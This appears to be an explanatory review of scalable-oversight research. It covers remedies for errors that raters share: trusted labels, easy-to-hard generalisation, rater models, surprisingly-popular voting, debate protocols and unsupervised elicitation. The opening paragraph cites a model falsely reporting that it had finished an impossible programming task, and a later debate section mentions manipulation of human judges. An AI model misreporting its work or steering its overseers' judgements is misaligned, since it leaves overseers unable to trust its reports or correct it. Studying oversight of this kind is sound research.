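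The argument is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models make misleading claims, including a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many such errors are currently easy to catch. The argument applies less to research whose results can be clearly tested, such as a proof that a computer can check.

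One possible reply is that agents could learn good judgement on tasks people can check and then apply it to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the most promising approaches. But developers would have to predict whether the judgement carries over, because they can't reliably score the agents on the harder tasks.

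## Which remedies work against errors that raters share?

More ratings of the same kind can't remove an error that all the raters share, so a remedy has to bring in information from another source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%.

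The proposed remedies add different information, and each relies on an assumption that the ratings alone can't confirm.

| Remedy | Information it adds | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | Correct answers to some items | They cover the kinds of item that raters get wrong |
| Training on easy items | Which items people judge well | The model applies the right rule to hard items too |
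| Modelling the rater | How people go wrong | The description of the rater is accurate |
| Asking for predictions | What raters expect others to say | Some raters know the right answer |
| Debate | Objections from a second AI | People judge most of the disputed points correctly |
| Elicitation without labels | What a model learned from text | The truth is the pattern that best fits together for the model |

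### A few correct labels

Trusted labels are the most direct remedy. If 5% of unanimous labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Finding which kind of item causes the mistakes takes more trusted labels, unless the developer already suspects a pattern.

Correct labels are expensive, so developers have to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using questions with two possible answers. They priced labels from a small language model at a hypothetical $0.10 each and correct labels at $1 each. They then trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the cheap labels first and the correct ones second. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

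| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A small budget buys too few correct labels for the model to learn much, so it is better spent on cheap labels, which at least improve the model. Once the model has learned most of what it can from those, any remaining money is better spent on correct labels.

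Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of what Llama 3 70B knew, but they didn't reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten labels, although OpenAI's earlier training may have made these questions especially easy for it. If a capable model already knows the answers, a few labels may be enough to show it which answers the developer wants.

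Those few labels have to include items on which the truth and people's beliefs differ, which are the hardest to find and label. Mallen and Belrose tried training a model on cheap labels, then buying correct labels for the items it was least sure about. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. This method could fail against shared errors, because a model that has learned a consistent mistake may be confident about the items that need checking. Also, the mistakes in their cheap labels came from a small model, and people's mistakes may be easier for a model to learn.

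Another approach is to correct the unreliable labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated unreliable raters with small models and with people who had little time. They found that repeatedly improving the labels helped more than the usual training on preference comparisons. But if the same people judge the improvements, a false belief they all share can remain in the labels after every round.

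### Training on items that people judge well

If people are reliable only on easy items, a developer can train on those and hope that the model gets the hard ones right too. This removes the wrong labels without anyone having to solve the hard items.

The results are sometimes very good. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), a language model that saw third-grade problems with their answers did almost as well on college problems as a model that saw college problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that reinforcement learning on easy maths problems worked much better than on hard problems alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to write solutions, training on only one level of difficulty worked less well overall than training on both. And the chess models that Burns and colleagues trained on easy puzzles didn't improve on the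 hardest ones. (Burns and colleagues caution that a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model.)

A model trained on correct labels for easy items could learn to report either the truth or what people would say, because the two are the same on those items. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature competes with the truth. One of their methods trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem. Other methods used no labels.

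When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

The probe trained on numbers did well on another task, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no method without labels exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With the 8B model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67.

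Developers also have to know which items people judge well, and agreement between raters isn't a safe guide to that.

### Modelling how raters go wrong

A developer can also keep the hard items and adjust for the rater's weaknesses. A 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, changes the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well a rater's choices are likely to match what the rater values. In a test with unreliable raters, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models built with existing methods did.

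A simple way to do this is to multiply the gap between two scores by a reliability β, which can differ from item to item:

chance of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s(B) − s(A))))

This is the ordinary formula when β is 1, and it treats the choice as a coin toss when β is 0. If the two scores start out equal, a comparison with a β of 0.25 pushes them apart a quarter as strongly as one with a β of 1. The reward model therefore learns mostly from the reliable comparisons, and may apply what it learns to the others.

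A low β models the rater as erratic, so it misdescribes someone who is consistently mistaken. In the earlier example, people chose the confident answer B over the accurate answer A 62% of the time. With enough comparisons of these two answers, the reward model has to match that figure.

| What the developer assumes | Estimated lead of B over A |
|---|---|
| Raters are reliable | 0.5 |
| Raters have a reliability of 0.25 on such pairs | 2.0 |
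| Raters are reliable but add 1.5 for a confident tone | −1.0 |

Assuming lower reliability makes the mistake worse, because erratic raters who still favour B must see a large difference between the answers. Only the last assumption puts A ahead, and if B is the better answer, it turns a correct judgement into a wrong one. All three assumptions fit the 62% equally well, so the developer needs trusted labels or experiments on how people judge to choose between them. Correcting the loss for random errors also required outside information, namely the error rates.

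Some methods estimate reliability from the ratings themselves. Huang, Zong and colleagues object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that the usual training treats pairs on which raters disagree the same as pairs on which they are unanimous. Giving disputed pairs less weight would reduce the influence of random errors, but if every rater made the same mistake, the resulting label would count as one of the most reliable.

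### Asking raters what other people will say

Raters can help reveal a shared mistake if some of them know that most people make it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

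One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues explain the method with a simplified model of this question:

1. If Philadelphia were the capital, about 95% of people would say yes. Since it isn't, only 67% do.
2. People know these two percentages, but they don't know which one applies.
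3. Those who say yes think that Philadelphia is probably the capital. On average, they expect 86% of people to say yes.
4. Those who say no think that it probably isn't, but they know that the mistake is common. They expect 71% to say yes.
5. The average prediction is 81%. Only 67% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and it is correct.

Nobody is certain whether the true share of yes votes is 67% or 95%, so every prediction lies between the two. The true share is 67% if the answer is no, which is below the average prediction, and 95% if the answer is yes, which is above it.

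The predictions are necessary because, in the model, a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, can produce the same votes with the same levels of confidence.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of people who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of people who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
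| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right.

In experiments with 490 items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals, but only by 14% on general knowledge. It also corrected a bias in judgements of modern art. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised this only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because all the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once for each person.

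The method can't help if the available evidence misleads everyone. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* tests a related method and predicts that it will help most on moderately hard and very hard questions, where a few people may know more than the rest. If an AI model's answer is too hard for any of its raters to judge, there may be no better-informed minority to identify.

The surprisingly popular method may also be less useful when the raters are language models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that the right answer's expected lead is no larger under this method than under a majority vote. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the method exploits in people, but this seems to conflict with the results on Colombian law. Two features of their analysis may matter more. They calculated each model's predictions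 of the others' answers from patterns in the ratings instead of asking for them, so the predictions added no information to the ratings. Their main proof also assumes that models err independently given the correct answer, which rules out shared errors.

### Letting a debater overrule the human

An AI model might detect a mistake that no human rater would. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Each system can point out flaws in the other's case, so the person only has to judge the points still in dispute.

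In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. In earlier experiments summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time. These results concern accuracy in general, and a debate could still fail to correct a false belief that the judge holds firmly.

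The mathematical guarantees for debate don't cover mistaken beliefs that raters share. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, outlined a possible safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which also assumes that human input is reliable enough to reward correct answers.

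#### Irving's protocol

Geoffrey Irving of AISI proposed a way to weaken this assumption. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people may be wrong on a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may also choose a rule for overruling the human, under two conditions:

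- Whenever the rule applies to a question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.
- The rule can apply to at most a fraction ε of questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case rests on one human answer, Bob overrules it and wins. If her case needs a majority of 25 answers and all 25 support her, Bob can reverse ten, but the other 15 are still a majority. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. If people really are wrong on no more than ten questions, their mistakes can't make her win with a false statement.

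A rule that covers every possible question would be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff is reset before each question and outputs whether to overrule the human on it. Sampling questions in advance shows whether Cliff overrules the human too often. However, Cliff has to predict a great deal about the debate before it happens.

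#### A fraction of which questions?

The guarantee depends on which questions count towards ε. Irving considers both the questions people normally receive and those that trained debaters end up asking them, which could be very different. People might get only 1% of ordinary statistics questions wrong, all of them about one well-known paradox. If the debaters learned to ask only about that paradox, people could be wrong every time.

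A developer can avoid this mismatch by running debates and measuring ε on the debaters' own questions. But those questions may be strange, and it is still an assumption that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections in the comments. One was that nobody can measure ε by experiment without true answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that more experts and more time can sometimes produce better answers, which would give some idea of the error rate if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. Irving admits this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much error the protocol can tolerate, which may be less than people make.

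Dai also objected that few true statements may have a robust enough argument. In his analogy, the debaters consult an oracle instead of a person. The oracle knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule every one of them, and Alice can win only if she can prove her case without the oracle. Irving's reply didn't address this analogy. If it carries over to people, the protocol would reject many true statements on specialised subjects. That is safer than accepting false ones, but it would make debate much less useful.

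Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple. Tiredness tends to cause fairly random mistakes, while manipulation can push people's mistakes in a chosen direction.

#### Later work on debate

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, also penalise fragile arguments. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, either shows that her case is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the smaller claims to debate next. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers as support. Bob then has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding such a paper by picking one of her cited papers at random. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers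 support the claim, one mistake could reverse the result, so Bob can object that her case is too sensitive.

With this protocol, it takes less work to catch Alice in a false claim, but a person still decides the last point, and the proof relies on that decision being correct. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human judgement as a black box. Further progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

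In a 2026 paper that Irving co-wrote, Bowkis and colleagues say that debate may not work for much of AI safety research because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, Alice's 25 supporting answers might all rely on the same flawed study. If the human judges don't notice the flaw, they make 25 mistakes at once, more than the ten the protocol allows for.

### Using what the model already knows

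A developer could also do without human labels and rely on what a model has learned from text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset so that the labels fit together as well as possible:

1. Give a few items, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another item and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given all the other labels.
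3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked correct.
4. Keep the changes if they improve the overall score, and usually discard them if they don't.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier items as well, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

The score rewards labels that the model can predict from one another:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given the others) − number of contradictions

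where α sets the balance between the two parts. The table compares models trained on these labels with models trained on correct or human ones.

| Task | Compared with | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | Correct labels | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | Correct labels | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Correct labels | 80.5% | 79.7% |
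| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | Human labels | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The blog posts are the best evidence that the method can overcome the limits of human raters, since the five people who tried the task were right only 60% of the time. The last row is weaker evidence because the "correct" answer there was the majority view of four people, so a mistake shared by most of them would have counted as correct.

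Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and programming. Another reward model gave these scores, so any errors it makes can't show up in the comparison.

#### When a false belief fits together just as well

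The score doesn't measure whether the labels are true. Suppose 100 claims about luck and health have two sets of labels, one based on the evidence and the other on folk beliefs, and neither set contains a contradiction. If the model assigns each label a probability of 90% in the evidence-based set and 95% in the other, the log probabilities add up to −10.5 and −5.1, so the folk beliefs get the higher score.

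The good result on common misconceptions shows that this doesn't always happen. But people have written a great deal about why those beliefs are false, and a model may have been trained on it. If nobody has corrected a mistake in writing, the false answers could easily be more predictable than the true ones.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this condition, proving that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's prior is close to the process that generated the data. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under that prior. If the prior assigns high probability to people's mistakes, labels that include them can have a shorter description than correct labels.

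The method also can't find a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen, Ankner and colleagues created pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

Canavan and colleagues tested several methods that don't use labels, including one similar to this but requiring less compute. The methods followed political leaning instead of factual accuracy, and their confidence was often about as high for political opinions as for maths problems with definite answers. Combining the results of many probes, or adding labels from an easy task, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful when there are no correct labels to test them against.
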